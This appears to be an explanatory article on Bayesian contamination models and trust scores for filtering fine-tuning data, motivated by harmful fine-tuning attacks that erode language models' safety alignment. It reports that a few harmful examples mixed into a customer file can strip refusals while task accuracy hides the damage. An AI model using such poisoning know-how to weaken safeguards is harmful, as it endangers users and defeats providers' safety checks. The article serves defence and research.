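# Probabilistic models of data trustworthiness for alignment-preserving training

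## What a trust score for training data is

A trust score for training data is the probability that a training example came from the source the trainer wanted to learn from, rather than from another source that got mixed in. Statisticians developed the underlying model in the 1960s to handle stray measurements. Trust scores matter for artificial intelligence because companies now train language models on data they did not write, and a small amount of the wrong data can make a model much less safe.

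### The practical problem

Before release, a language model usually goes through safety alignment, a round of training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests and still help with ordinary ones. Some providers then let customers fine-tune the aligned model. The customer uploads a file of examples, the provider trains the model a little further on them, and the customer gets a private version. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind, each example consists of a prompt and the response the model should give. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50.

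Ten examples are also enough to do harm. In January 2024, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) described an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned two models on 10 openly harmful examples. The training cost $0.20 on OpenAI's service and overrode many of the models' safeguards. The models became more willing to give bomb-making instructions and malware code, although the researchers had never trained them on those tasks.

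A customer's file is more likely to mix a few harmful examples with many good ones. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on 1,000 examples of a simple task (judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive) and replaced a growing share of them with harmful ones. They then gave the model 1,000 instructions from a safety dataset and used a separate moderation model to classify the outputs. The harmful score is the percentage of outputs it classified as unsafe, so lower is better.

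| Harmful share of the file | Harmful score | Accuracy on the customer's task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 81.5 |
| 5% | 21.9 | 91.7 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 93.1 |
| 15% | 49.3 | 92.7 |
| 20% | 61.7 | 92.9 |

Fifty harmful examples in a thousand raised the harmful score from 1.3 to 21.9. Accuracy on the film reviews also rose, so a provider who checked only the customer's task would have noticed nothing wrong. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, treat this as part of the attack because the intact task performance hides the loss of safety. The damage varies considerably between models. When 10 percent of the examples were harmful, the harmful score was 25.5 for Alibaba's Qwen2 7B and 64.3 for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

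Fine-tuning providers do check for harmful content. According to *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft scans a customer's file for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and stops the job if anything exceeds a set severity. It then tests the finished model and blocks deployment if too many of its outputs are harmful. OpenAI is ending its fine-tuning service. Its *Deprecations* page gives May 7, 2026 as the closing date for new organisations and January 6, 2027 as the end of new training jobs for everyone else. But Microsoft was still promoting its own service in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), and Thinking Machines Lab opened its Tinker service to general use in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). Anyone can also download an open model and fine-tune it at home.

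Training is alignment-preserving if the model is still safe afterward and also good at the new task. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, state the goal roughly as fine-tuning on a subset of the customer's data so that the model's score on a safety test stays above a threshold and the model remains useful. Both requirements are necessary, because a provider who discards every example preserves alignment perfectly but has no fine-tuned model to sell. The safety requirement concerns the model's behavior, which can differ from what it represents internally. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) points to evidence that a model may still encode that a request is harmful after it has stopped refusing.

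### Loss, data weights and preference pairs

Training works by reducing a loss. For each example, the loss is a number that is large when the model assigns a low probability to the desired response, and small when it assigns a high one. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to bring down the average loss over the whole file. Every example therefore pulls on the parameters, and by default the trainer counts them all equally. A data weight changes that. If L(θ, xᵢ) is the loss on example i, the program minimises

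w₁L(θ, x₁) + w₂L(θ, x₂) + … + wₙL(θ, xₙ)

and an example with weight 0 has no influence at all. Filtering a dataset is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

Some training uses preference pairs instead of single correct responses. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label showing which one an annotator preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the trainer first fits a reward model to these pairs. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a reward model. The typical error in preference data is a flipped label, which marks the worse response as preferred.

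### The contamination model and Bayes' rule

Picture each training example as the result of a biased coin toss. With probability 1 − ε the example is a draw from the clean distribution f, the source the trainer wants to learn from. With probability ε it is a draw from the contaminating distribution g. The trainer sees the example but not the coin. The probability of an observation y whose source is unknown is then the mixture likelihood:

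(1 − ε) f(y) + ε g(y)

The number ε is the contamination fraction. Statisticians call this formula the Tukey-Huber contamination model, and Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise Outliers*, describe it as the most common way to formalise the problem, with ε below one half. Researchers who study fine-tuning use the same model. Akram and colleagues treat the customer's dataset as a mixture of a benign and a harmful distribution. The formula is the same whether the customer included the harmful data deliberately or, as *Antibody* (2026) notes is possible, by accident.

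The coin toss is an idealisation. Experimenters usually fix the count, so a file of 1,000 examples with ε = 0.05 holds exactly 50 contaminants, whereas independent tosses would give anything from about 36 to 64. The rate can also vary within a file. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) gives every data point its own rate, which would suit a file assembled from careful and careless suppliers. ε also depends on what counts as one observation. Hubert and colleagues calculate that if each of 14 entries in a record independently goes wrong 5 percent of the time, 51 percent of the records contain at least one bad entry. By the same arithmetic, if ε is 0.05 for the turns of a 14-turn dialogue and errors are independent, ε is 0.51 for whole dialogues.

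To score one example, Bayes' rule combines three ingredients. The prior is the probability of contamination before anyone looks at the example, which is ε. The likelihoods f(y) and g(y) measure how probable the example is under each source. The posterior is the probability of contamination after looking:

P(contaminated | y) = ε g(y) / [(1 − ε) f(y) + ε g(y)]

This is the contamination probability, and the trust score is one minus it. The rule is easier to use with odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

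posterior odds of contamination = ε/(1 − ε) × g(y)/f(y)

The first factor is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how probable the observation is under the contaminating distribution relative to the clean one.

Suppose ε = 0.05 and the trainer looks only at whether a response opens with an eager phrase such as "Sure, here is how". If 38 percent of contaminating examples and 2 percent of clean ones open that way, the likelihood ratio for the phrase is 38/2 = 19. The prior odds of contamination are 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19, so the posterior odds are 1 to 1, a contamination probability of 0.5. Counting examples in a file of 1,000 gives the same answer, since 19 of the 50 contaminants and 19 of the 950 clean examples have the phrase. The probability is only 0.5, despite the high likelihood ratio, because contamination was rare to begin with. Reaching 0.95 from the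 same prior would require a likelihood ratio of 361.

Classical robust statistics, as Hubert and colleagues stress, aims to learn about f while assuming nothing about g. This is sensible for estimating an average, but it cannot produce a contamination probability for a single example, because the formula requires a value for g(y).

### Five things people call bad data

People use "bad data" to mean at least five different things. In one example, a bookshop fine-tunes a model on its own customer service log, f.

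| Kind | What makes an item this kind | An example that is (almost) only this |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | It lies far from most of the data | A correct, polite reply to a customer who wrote in Latin |
| Contaminant | It came from g | A correct, polite reply from another bookshop's log, pasted in by mistake, that reads like all the others |
| Mislabelled item | Its recorded label is wrong | A complaint that a clerk filed as praise |
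| Low-quality item | It is poor material to learn from | A correct answer consisting of one misspelt word |
| Harmful item | Training on it makes the model less safe | A correct, well-written reply from the shop's own log that happens to loosen the model's refusals |

The Latin reply is a reason not to delete outliers without checking them. Hubert and colleagues note that an outlier may be a gross error or valuable information. The pasted-in reply, by contrast, is equally likely under both distributions, so the likelihood ratio is 1, the posterior equals the prior, and reading the text more closely won't reveal where it came from.

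The misfiled complaint is harder to treat as a separate case. If f is the log as the clerks keep it, mistakes included, the complaint is a clean draw with a wrong label. If f is the log as it would look with every complaint filed correctly, any item with a wrong label is a contaminant by definition. The trainer has to choose between these definitions. For preference pairs, the second is the natural choice, since the trainer wants to learn the preference, not the labeling mistake.

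There is decent evidence for the harmful example in the table, even if it looks contrived. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites findings that fine-tuning on benign data can weaken safety even when the customer means no harm, and treats the decline as a structural property of fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues, in the paper on GradShield, cite an experiment in which 100 outliers picked from benign datasets were enough to push a model towards harmful behaviour. Alarming content can also be good for safety. In *Antibody*, the provider's alignment data includes a question about how to make a bomb, followed by a refusal. A question about writing a software virus, followed by a yes, is the sort of example that does damage. A filter that checked only for dangerous topics would remove both.

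A trust score measures contamination and nothing else in the table. A provider who wants to catch harmful examples has to choose a g that produces them. Even then, a perfect trust score would not flag the bookshop's own refusal-loosening reply, because that reply came from f.

### Calibration, interpretability and stability

A trust score is a probability, so it can be checked for calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the scores are calibrated, about 80 percent of the items scored 0.8 are clean. Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram, which groups examples by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). It plots each group's average score on the horizontal axis against the share of the group that is clean on the vertical axis. Calibrated scores lie along the diagonal, and a point below it means that group's scores were too high.

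Calibration alone is a weak requirement. In the file of 1,000 with 50 contaminants, a method that assigns every example a trust score of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated and tells the trainer nothing about which examples to drop. The Brier score penalises this as well as miscalibration. It is the average of (trust score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a clean example and 0 for a contaminated one, and lower is better. The flat 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.0475. Bayes' rule with the eager phrase assigns 0.5 to the 38 examples that contain it and about 0.968 to the other 962, which is also calibrated and brings the Brier score down to 0.0395. A blunt filter that assigns 0 to everything with the phrase and 1 to everything else is wrong about 19 clean examples and 31 contaminated ones. Its Brier score is 0.050, slightly worse than not looking at the data at all. (All of this requires knowing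 which examples were contaminated, which a provider with a fresh customer file does not.)

A score should also be interpretable, in the narrow sense that one can name the event whose probability it gives, namely that this example came from this f and not from this g. Many published scores, including useful ones, are not interpretable in this sense. The best-performing version of Hu and colleagues' Bayesian Data Scheduler uses data weights that sum to 1 over the whole file. In a file of 1,000 examples, the average weight is therefore 0.001, which does not mean that an average example has a one in a thousand chance of being clean. GradShield's score estimates how much a training step on the example would lower the model's safety. It can be negative and has no fixed upper limit. A trainer can use either score to rank examples, but cannot read it as a probability.

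The last requirement is stability, which means that reasonable people who start from different priors should end up with similar scores. Akram and colleagues assume that the provider does not know the harmful share of a customer's file, which seems realistic, so ε is often a guess. With the likelihood ratio of 19 from the worked example, a provider who guesses ε = 0.01 gets a contamination probability of 0.16, and one who guesses 0.20 gets 0.83. With a likelihood ratio of 10,000, the same guesses give 0.990 and 0.9996, so the disagreement hardly matters.

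## How a mixture likelihood scores each observation

The example of the eager phrase took both likelihoods as given. Usually they are unknown, and the trainer has to use a single file both to describe the clean source and to judge which items came from it. This is circular, because estimating f requires setting aside the bad points, which can't be identified without f. Statisticians learned to do both at once on small sets of measurements, where the arithmetic is easy to follow.

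### Two models of a bad measurement

Suppose clean measurements follow a normal distribution N(μ, σ²) with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. In the shifted-mean model, a bad measurement follows N(μ + Aᵢ, σ²), which has the same spread but a different centre. The shift Aᵢ is specific to observation i. The inflated-variance model keeps the centre and widens the spread, so a bad measurement follows N(μ, τ²σ²) with τ greater than 1. *Parsimonious mixtures of multivariate contaminated normal distributions* (Punzo and McNicholas, 2013) traces this model to John Tukey's work of 1960. George Box and George Tiao gave it a Bayesian treatment in 1968.

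The two models are closely related. Aᵢ is unknown in advance, so a Bayesian gives it a prior, typically normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Averaging over that prior turns the shifted distribution into N(μ, σ² + s²), which has the original centre and a wider spread. Justel and Peña (1996), in *Gibbs Sampling Will Fail in Outlier Problems with Strong Masking*, cite a proof that for large τ the two models give essentially the same probabilities.

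For the inflated-variance model the likelihood ratio has a simple form. Write z = (y − μ)/σ for the distance from the centre in standard deviations. Then

g(y)/f(y) = (1/τ) × exp[(z²/2)(1 − 1/τ²)]

The factor 1/τ appears because g spreads its probability over a range τ times as wide, which lowers its density near the centre. A point exactly at the centre has a ratio of 1/τ, which counts as evidence that the point is clean. Far from the centre, the exponential factor grows very fast and outweighs 1/τ.

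Both models describe stray points that could fall on either side of the true value. Punzo and McNicholas note that the inflated normal cannot represent contamination that falls on only one side or clusters tightly. Fifty harmful examples written in one style would probably form such a cluster.

### The hidden indicator

Each observation has a hidden indicator δᵢ that records its coin toss, equal to 1 if the observation came from g and 0 if it came from f. Summing the joint density of yᵢ and δᵢ over the two values of δᵢ gives the mixture likelihood, and the contamination probability P(δᵢ = 1 | yᵢ) is the share of that sum due to the term ε g(yᵢ). If μ and σ were known, each observation could be scored without reference to the others.

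When μ and σ are unknown, the observations depend on one another. The score of one point depends on where μ is, and the estimate of μ depends on which other points count as clean. An exact answer has to average over every way of labelling the observations as clean or not. There are 2ⁿ labellings for n observations, which is 32,768 for fifteen observations and about a trillion for forty. In 1980 the statistician Peter Freeman wrote that the Bayesian outlier models then available worked only on small samples, unless one considered at most two outliers.

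### The Gibbs sampler

Verdinelli and Wasserman (1991), in *Bayesian analysis of outlier problems using the Gibbs sampler*, got round the counting problem by random sampling. A Gibbs sampler draws from a complicated joint distribution by drawing one unknown at a time while holding the rest fixed. For the shifted-mean model, it starts from arbitrary values and repeats these steps:

1. Take every observation currently marked as contaminated and subtract its current shift Aᵢ. The corrected data now behave like an ordinary clean sample.
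2. Draw a new μ. With a flat prior, it comes from a normal distribution centred on the average of the corrected data, with variance σ²/n.
3. Draw a new σ² from its distribution given the corrected data and the new μ.
4. For each observation, compute the contamination probability as if μ, σ and Aᵢ were known. Toss a coin with that probability to set the new δᵢ.
5. Draw a new shift for each observation. If δᵢ = 1, the draw falls near the gap yᵢ − μ. If δᵢ = 0, the data hold no information about the shift, so the draw comes from the prior.

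Each step is no harder than a textbook exercise. After enough sweeps, the current values are a draw from the joint posterior of all the unknowns. Running many chains gives many such draws, each containing a mean, a spread and every point's label.

The contamination probability of an observation is the average of its step 4 probabilities over the chains. Because μ and σ vary from chain to chain, this average accounts for the uncertainty about them. We can also use the scenarios to estimate probabilities for the whole file. For instance, the probability that nothing is contaminated is the share of scenarios in which every δᵢ is 0. Treating ε as unknown too adds only one more draw per sweep.

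### Darwin's plants

Verdinelli and Wasserman tried the method on a dataset of Charles Darwin's that outlier researchers have used for decades. According to R Documentation's *Differences in heights between plants*, it contains 15 height differences between paired self-fertilised and cross-fertilised plants grown in the same conditions. The differences average 20.9, and two of them, −67 and −48, look out of place.

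With ε = 0.05 and nearly flat priors on the other parameters, −67 had a contamination probability of almost 0.40, and −48 had one slightly over 0.20. The largest value, 75, had the next highest, at 0.075. The probability was 0.435 that no point was an outlier, 0.335 that exactly one was, 0.180 that two were, 0.035 that three were and 0.015 that four were.

A rule that drops any point with a contamination probability above 0.5 would therefore drop nothing, even though the file more likely than not contains at least one contaminant (1 − 0.435 = 0.565). The data lowered the probability that all 15 points are clean only slightly, from 0.46 (0.95¹⁵) to 0.435, but they concentrated the probability of contamination on two points.

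The estimate of μ improves without a decision to keep or drop either of the two low values. Leaving out both would raise the average from 20.9 to 33.0. The posterior for μ moves part of the way toward 33.0, because the low values are discounted in some scenarios and kept in others.

These figures are approximate. They come from 200 chains of 15 sweeps each, so 0.435 means 87 chains out of 200, with a standard error of about 0.035. Fifteen sweeps is also rather short. The prior for the shifts had a standard deviation of 1,000, and a chain that has labelled −67 as clean draws its next shift from that prior. The draw will only occasionally land near the real gap of about 90 and give the point a fair chance of changing its label. Verdinelli and Wasserman judged convergence by eye, comparing three repeats of the whole run.

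### The expectation-maximisation algorithm

The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm uses the same indicators but does no random drawing. It starts with a guess at μ and σ and alternates between two steps. The expectation step computes each contamination probability pᵢ at the current μ and σ. The maximisation step re-estimates μ and σ from all the data, giving observation i the data weight

wᵢ = 1 − pᵢ + pᵢ/τ²

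The new μ is the weighted average of the observations, and the new σ² is the weighted sum of squared deviations divided by n. A point has weight 1 if it is certainly clean and 1/τ² if it is certainly contaminated. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. This version holds ε and τ fixed, but Punzo and McNicholas estimate them too.

EM returns one value of μ, one of σ, and a contamination probability for each point that treats those two values as exact. No round can lower the likelihood, so the algorithm climbs to a peak, but there may be a higher peak elsewhere. The Darwin data happen to show this well. With the inflated-variance model, ε = 0.05 and τ = 5, the answer depends on the starting point:

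| Starting guess based on | Final μ | Final σ | Contamination probability of −67 | Contamination probability of −48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 values | 22 | 35 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| The 13 values other than −67 and −48 | 32 | 21 | 0.998 | 0.92 |

In the first row the plants vary a lot and the low values are part of that variation, while in the second the plants are fairly uniform and the low values are almost certainly errors. The two solutions fit nearly equally well, with the likelihood about 1.6 times higher for the first. Running EM once would produce one of these rows and no indication that the other exists. The averages from the Gibbs sampler, about 0.40 and 0.20, came from a somewhat different g, but they lie between the rows, as expected of a method that gives some weight to both.

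Lauer (2001), in *A Mixture Approach to Novelty Detection Using Training Data with Outliers*, describes a related problem. If the trainer fixes g in advance and EM fits only f, excluding a clean point at the edge of the data from f lowers the total likelihood only slightly, because g gives the point a minimum likelihood whatever f is. EM can then settle on an f that is too narrow and treat good data as outliers. Lauer therefore used a sampling method close to Gibbs for all the experiments. EM is still popular because it is fast, and researchers also use it to estimate the reliability of human annotators.

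### A fusion experiment in 2026

Box and Tiao's model is still used routinely. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Outlier-Robust Bayesian Profile Fitting for Magnetically Confined Plasmas*, made it the default for KSTAR, a South Korean fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnets. Their software fits a seven-parameter curve to measurements, such as temperature, taken at different positions in the plasma. Individual measuring channels sometimes fail in ways their error bars do not reflect, for example when stray laser light gets into a detector. Analysts used to remove such channels by hand, which is impractical for thousands of time slices and hard for others to reproduce.

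The software sums out the indicators instead of sampling them, so it draws only the seven curve parameters, using the mixture likelihood. For each of the 28,000 draws it keeps, it computes every channel's contamination probability by Bayes' rule, and then it averages each channel's probabilities across the draws. These averages estimate the same quantity as the Gibbs sampler.

In this model σ is the error bar that the instrument reports, so z counts standard errors between the measurement and the curve. The default settings are ε = 0.003 and τ = 20. To find where a channel becomes more likely bad than good, set the posterior odds to 1:

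ε/(1 − ε) × (1/τ) × exp[(z²/2)(1 − 1/τ²)] = 1

Solving for z gives

z² = 2 ln[τ(1 − ε)/ε] / (1 − 1/τ²)

With the default settings, τ(1 − ε)/ε is 6,647 and its natural logarithm is 8.80. Doubling that and dividing by 0.9975 gives 17.65, and the square root is 4.2. The same formula gives the probability at other distances:

| Distance from the curve (standard errors) | Contamination probability |
|---|---|
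| 0 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.975 |
| 6 | 0.9999 |

A deviation of two or three standard errors barely affects the score, but a deviation of five makes it nearly certain under the model that the channel is bad. If the error bars are right, a clean channel falls beyond the threshold of 4.2 standard errors only about once in 37,000 measurements. Under the model's own g, about 17 percent of bad channels fall within the threshold by chance and pass as good. Moving the threshold can't separate them from clean channels at the same distance.

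Kim and colleagues show one time slice in which three of 27 temperature channels had contamination probabilities above 0.5. An ordinary fit, which assumed every channel was reliable, gave a width of 0.283 for the steep edge region, on a scale where the plasma's radius is roughly 1. The mixture fit gave 0.121 and followed most of the data. It also gave a core temperature of 2.05 kiloelectronvolts, which the ordinary fit overestimated by about 0.5.

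Kim and colleagues describe the values of ε and τ as "operational robustness settings", and ε = 0.003 should not be read as the failure rate of the instruments. At that failure rate, three or more bad channels out of 27 would occur less than once in 10,000 slices. This slice is not a random one, however, because they chose it to show the method at work. They also note that a real structure in the plasma that the seven-parameter curve cannot reproduce would produce high scores even if the detector were working properly. Sivia goes further in *Dealing with Duff Data* and argues that detecting an outlier is a sign of an inadequate model.

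### Outlier scores with no second source

Some Bayesian outlier methods do not use g. *A Bayesian approach to outlier detection and residual analysis* (Chaloner and Brant, 1988) defines an outlier as an observation with a large random error, generated by the model under consideration. The score is the posterior probability that the error exceeds k standard deviations. The true regression line is uncertain, so the true error is too, and the score can take any value between 0 and 1.

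The user still has to choose k. The software described in R Documentation's *Bayes.outlier* accepts either k or a prior probability that the sample contains no outliers. For 15 observations and a prior probability of 0.95, k must satisfy P(|Z| ≤ k)¹⁵ = 0.95 for a standard normal Z, which gives k ≈ 2.93.

This score is the probability that an observation lies far from its expected value, not the probability that it is contaminated. In 1,000 draws from a normal distribution with no contamination, about three will lie more than 3 standard deviations from the mean. Chaloner and Brant's method would correctly give those draws high scores, but a trainer who deleted them would be deleting clean data, so one minus the score is not a trust score.

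The Student t model also does without a second source. It replaces the normal distribution with one that has heavier tails, so extreme values are less surprising and pull less on the mean. Verdinelli and Wasserman write it as a normal distribution whose variance differs from point to point. Observation i has variance σ²/Wᵢ, where Wᵢ is a hidden positive number with a gamma prior. If the t distribution has α degrees of freedom (fewer means heavier tails), the average of Wᵢ given the observation, μ and σ is

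(α + 1)/(α + z²)

With α = 3, the t model's weight is 1.33 at the centre, 0.33 at three standard deviations and 0.14 at five. Under the KSTAR settings, the weights from the EM formula would be 0.99 at three and 0.03 at five. The t model thus discounts moderately distant points that the mixture gives nearly full weight, but it gives more weight than the mixture does to very distant ones.

Wᵢ is a data weight that can exceed 1. No value of it separates clean observations from contaminated ones, because the t model has a continuous range of variances, while the mixture has two. This may not matter for estimating μ. Verdinelli and Wasserman found that their posterior for μ hardly changed when they treated α as unknown, even though their 15 observations provided almost no information about α. But a trainer can't use a t model to identify which examples came from another source.

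### When outliers hide one another

The Darwin data contain a mild case of masking, in which one outlier goes undetected because of others. The values −67 and −48 lie 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations below the mean of all 15 values, so neither looks alarming. They lie 4.6 and 3.8 standard deviations below the mean when both statistics are computed from the other 13 values. Each low value lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation, which makes the other look more normal. Swamping is the opposite error, in which outliers make a good point look bad.

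In 1988 the statistician Anthony O'Hagan argued that masking is not a problem for the Bayesian approach. Verdinelli and Wasserman repeat his reason: the contamination probability of each point averages over the possibility that other points are outliers too. The Darwin data allow a check. Justel and Peña (1996), in *Bayesian Unmasking in Linear Models*, give the posterior probability of any particular set of outliers under the inflated-variance model. For a simple mean with vague priors, the weight of a set of m outliers, relative to no outliers at all, is

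[ε/((1 − ε)τ)]ᵐ × √(n/W) × (S₀/S)^((n − 1)/2)

Here each suspected outlier counts as 1/τ² of an observation, W is the total count on that basis, and S is the sum of squared deviations from the mean with the same weighting. S₀ is the ordinary sum of squares. The first factor penalises every accusation, and the last rewards a set whose removal makes the remaining data much tighter. With ε = 0.05 and τ = 5, and the other 13 plants assumed clean, the four possibilities come out as follows:

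| −67 | −48 | Relative weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 1 | 0.54 |
| contaminated | clean | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| clean | contaminated | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| contaminated | contaminated | 0.41 | 0.22 |

If −67 is clean, the probability that −48 is contaminated is 0.07. If −67 is contaminated, it is 0.52. The overall probability that −48 is contaminated is the weighted average of these, 0.26, and the overall probability for −67 is 0.42. So O'Hagan's argument holds here. The method considers whether the pair is contaminated as well as whether each observation is, and it gives the pair a weight of 0.41, about 14 times the product of the separate weights.

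Verdinelli and Wasserman thought they saw the same benefit in records of O-ring trouble on 23 space shuttle launches, where their model allowed for a chance that each outcome had been recorded as its opposite. An incident at 63°F, which an earlier analysis had not flagged, had a contamination probability of 0.05. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because the average prior probability of contamination was also 0.05.

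Justel and Peña showed in their paper on strong masking that the Gibbs sampler can estimate this average very badly. They used the inflated-variance model for regression, in which the clean data lie near a line or plane instead of around a single mean. One of their test sets has 75 artificial observations designed to produce masking. Observations 1 to 10 are outliers, and 11 to 14 are good points that also lie far from the rest. Justel and Peña ran 1,000 chains from different starting values. After 2,000 sweeps the sampler had missed all ten outliers and given the four good points contamination probabilities of almost 1. These probabilities looked stable and had not changed after 30,000 sweeps.

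The cause is leverage, the pull that an observation has on the fitted line when its inputs are far from those of the other observations. If a chain starts with several of the ten outliers labelled clean, the line passes close to them. Step 4 then gives them low contamination probabilities because they are near the line, and the next line passes close to them again. Relabelling one outlier at a time does not help, because the remaining ones keep the line in place. The chain can escape only by relabelling the whole group in a single sweep. If each of ten points has a 0.01 chance of changing its label, that happens on average once in 10²⁰ sweeps.

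Many outliers alone do not cause this. On 40 simulated values around a single mean, 30 percent of them contaminated, the sampler converged, though slowly. On 21 days of data from a chemical plant, where the outliers did not mask one another, it found four known outliers in under 200 sweeps. When Justel and Peña restarted the difficult cases with the true outliers already marked as contaminated, the sampler converged quickly to the right answer.

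Nobody has that information in advance, so the method in their paper on unmasking gets it from the failed runs. Each chain starts with only a few randomly chosen points classified as good. When four points are chosen from the set of 75, about 56 percent of chains start with no outliers among them and go on to find all ten. The other chains miss the outliers and flag four good points instead. Across chains, therefore, the indicators of the ten outliers rise and fall together, and those of the four good points move in the opposite direction. Justel and Peña identify these groups from the covariances between indicators, mark every member as contaminated, and restart. On the second run, the ten outliers had contamination probabilities of 1.00 and the four good points had probabilities below 0.02. The method also found all 20 outliers in a set of 50, where two competing methods failed.

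Stability after a restart is still weak evidence, since the wrong answer was also stable for 30,000 sweeps. A better test is to compare the two candidate sets of outliers directly, using the formula for the probability of a set, which does not require a chain to move from one to the other.

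## When data alone cannot separate clean from contaminated

The outlier models so far assumed the shapes of f and g were known. If they are unknown, collecting more data may not help. A trainer with unlimited data would know the mixture likelihood m(y) = (1 − ε)f(y) + εg(y) exactly, but would still have to infer ε, f and g from m. A quantity is identifiable if two different values of it can never produce the same distribution of observations. If two values do produce the same distribution, no amount of the same kind of data can distinguish them.

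### Moving clean data into the contaminating source

Suppose the trainer knows f exactly, which is generous. Take a share c of the file, no larger than 1 − ε, away from the clean source and credit it to the contaminating one:

m = (1 − ε − c) f + (ε + c) g′, where g′ = (εg + cf)/(ε + c)

Multiplying out the last term gives εg + cf, so the two c terms cancel and m stays the same. g′ is a distribution because it is a weighted average of two distributions. A contamination fraction of ε + c therefore fits the data exactly as well as ε. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) give this argument in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* and point out that even ε = 1 remains possible.

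The eager phrase shows what this does to the scores. It opened 2 percent of the clean responses and 3.8 percent of the whole file. A trainer who knows only these two figures could believe any row of this table, of which the second is the original example:

| ε | Share of contaminating responses with the phrase | Contamination probability with the phrase | Contamination probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
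| 0.018 | 100% | 0.48 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 38% | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 20% | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 5.6% | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 3.8% | 1 | 1 |

If the trainer does not know f either, and nothing restricts f and g, any set of trust scores fits any dataset. For any assignment of trust scores t(y) to the possible observations, the trainer can set 1 − ε to the average score over the file, f(y) to t(y)m(y)/(1 − ε), and g(y) to (1 − t(y))m(y)/ε. These choices reproduce m exactly, and applying Bayes' rule to them returns the same scores t(y).

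### Irreducibility

The table cannot include an ε below 0.018, because the phrase could not then reach 3.8 percent of the file even if every contaminating response had it. In general, when f is known, the smallest possible ε is one minus the minimum of m(y)/f(y). Blanchard, Lee and Scott propose taking this smallest value as the answer, and they state that it is correct as long as g is not itself a mixture of f and another distribution. Later authors call such a g irreducible with respect to f.

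Equivalently, the likelihood ratio g(y)/f(y) comes arbitrarily close to 0 somewhere. In other words, the clean source must produce some kind of observation that the contaminating source practically never does. Under this condition, the trainer can get ε from f and m, then g by subtraction, then a trust score for every observation, without assuming a shape for g.

According to *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013), irreducibility holds for two normal distributions with different centres if f is at least as spread out as g. It fails for the inflated-variance model, where the likelihood ratio never drops below 1/τ. With ε = 0.05 and τ = 5, an estimator that relied on irreducibility would return 0.04. Irreducibility also fails for the eager phrase, because 62 percent of the contaminating responses lack the phrase, so the same estimator would return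 0.018 instead of 0.05.

Both errors make the file look cleaner than it is, as always happens when irreducibility fails. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023) describe real cases of this failure in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*. For example, a physicist who wants to know how much of a radiation measurement comes from caesium-137 knows the caesium spectrum, but the background covers every energy that caesium emits. The paper shows that a weaker condition than irreducibility is enough. The trainer only needs to know the highest trust score within some region of the data. If an expert had established that 96.8 percent of the responses without the eager phrase are clean, the trainer could multiply 0.968 by the ratio m/f for those responses, 0.982, and recover the true clean share of 0.95.

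Even under irreducibility, a provider with finite samples can show that a file contains contamination but cannot certify that it contains none. Blanchard, Lee and Scott construct a lower confidence bound on ε that holds for any f and g. They also prove that, for continuous data, no useful upper bound of this kind exists, because contamination can be arbitrarily hard to tell from clean data.

### Twenty-one students who said yes

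Yes-or-no answers are the barest case, since they have no shape to exploit. Verdinelli and Wasserman took up an example in which researchers asked 104 college students whether they had ever beaten someone up, and 21 said yes. Let r be the share of students who really had, and let ε be the probability that a student's recorded answer is the opposite of the truth. Then

P(yes) = r(1 − ε) + (1 − r)ε

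The survey provides one number, about 0.20, for two unknowns. All of these combinations produce 20 percent yes answers:

| Switching rate ε | True rate r | Probability that a yes is false | Probability that a no is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.167 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |

Verdinelli and Wasserman needed priors to get a single answer. They used a beta(2, 8) distribution, with mean 0.2, for the true rate r, and a beta(2, 18) distribution, with mean 0.1, for the switching rate ε. They followed an earlier analysis by Winkler and Gaba, who drew on a 1966 study that checked self-reports of this sort with polygraphs and interviews.

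With these priors, a yes had a 0.35 probability of being false, and a no had a 0.01 probability of being false. A yes was more likely to be false because there were only 21 yeses, and the large group of students who never beat anyone up was the source of the false ones. The 83 noes included few false ones because those came from the small group who had beaten someone up.

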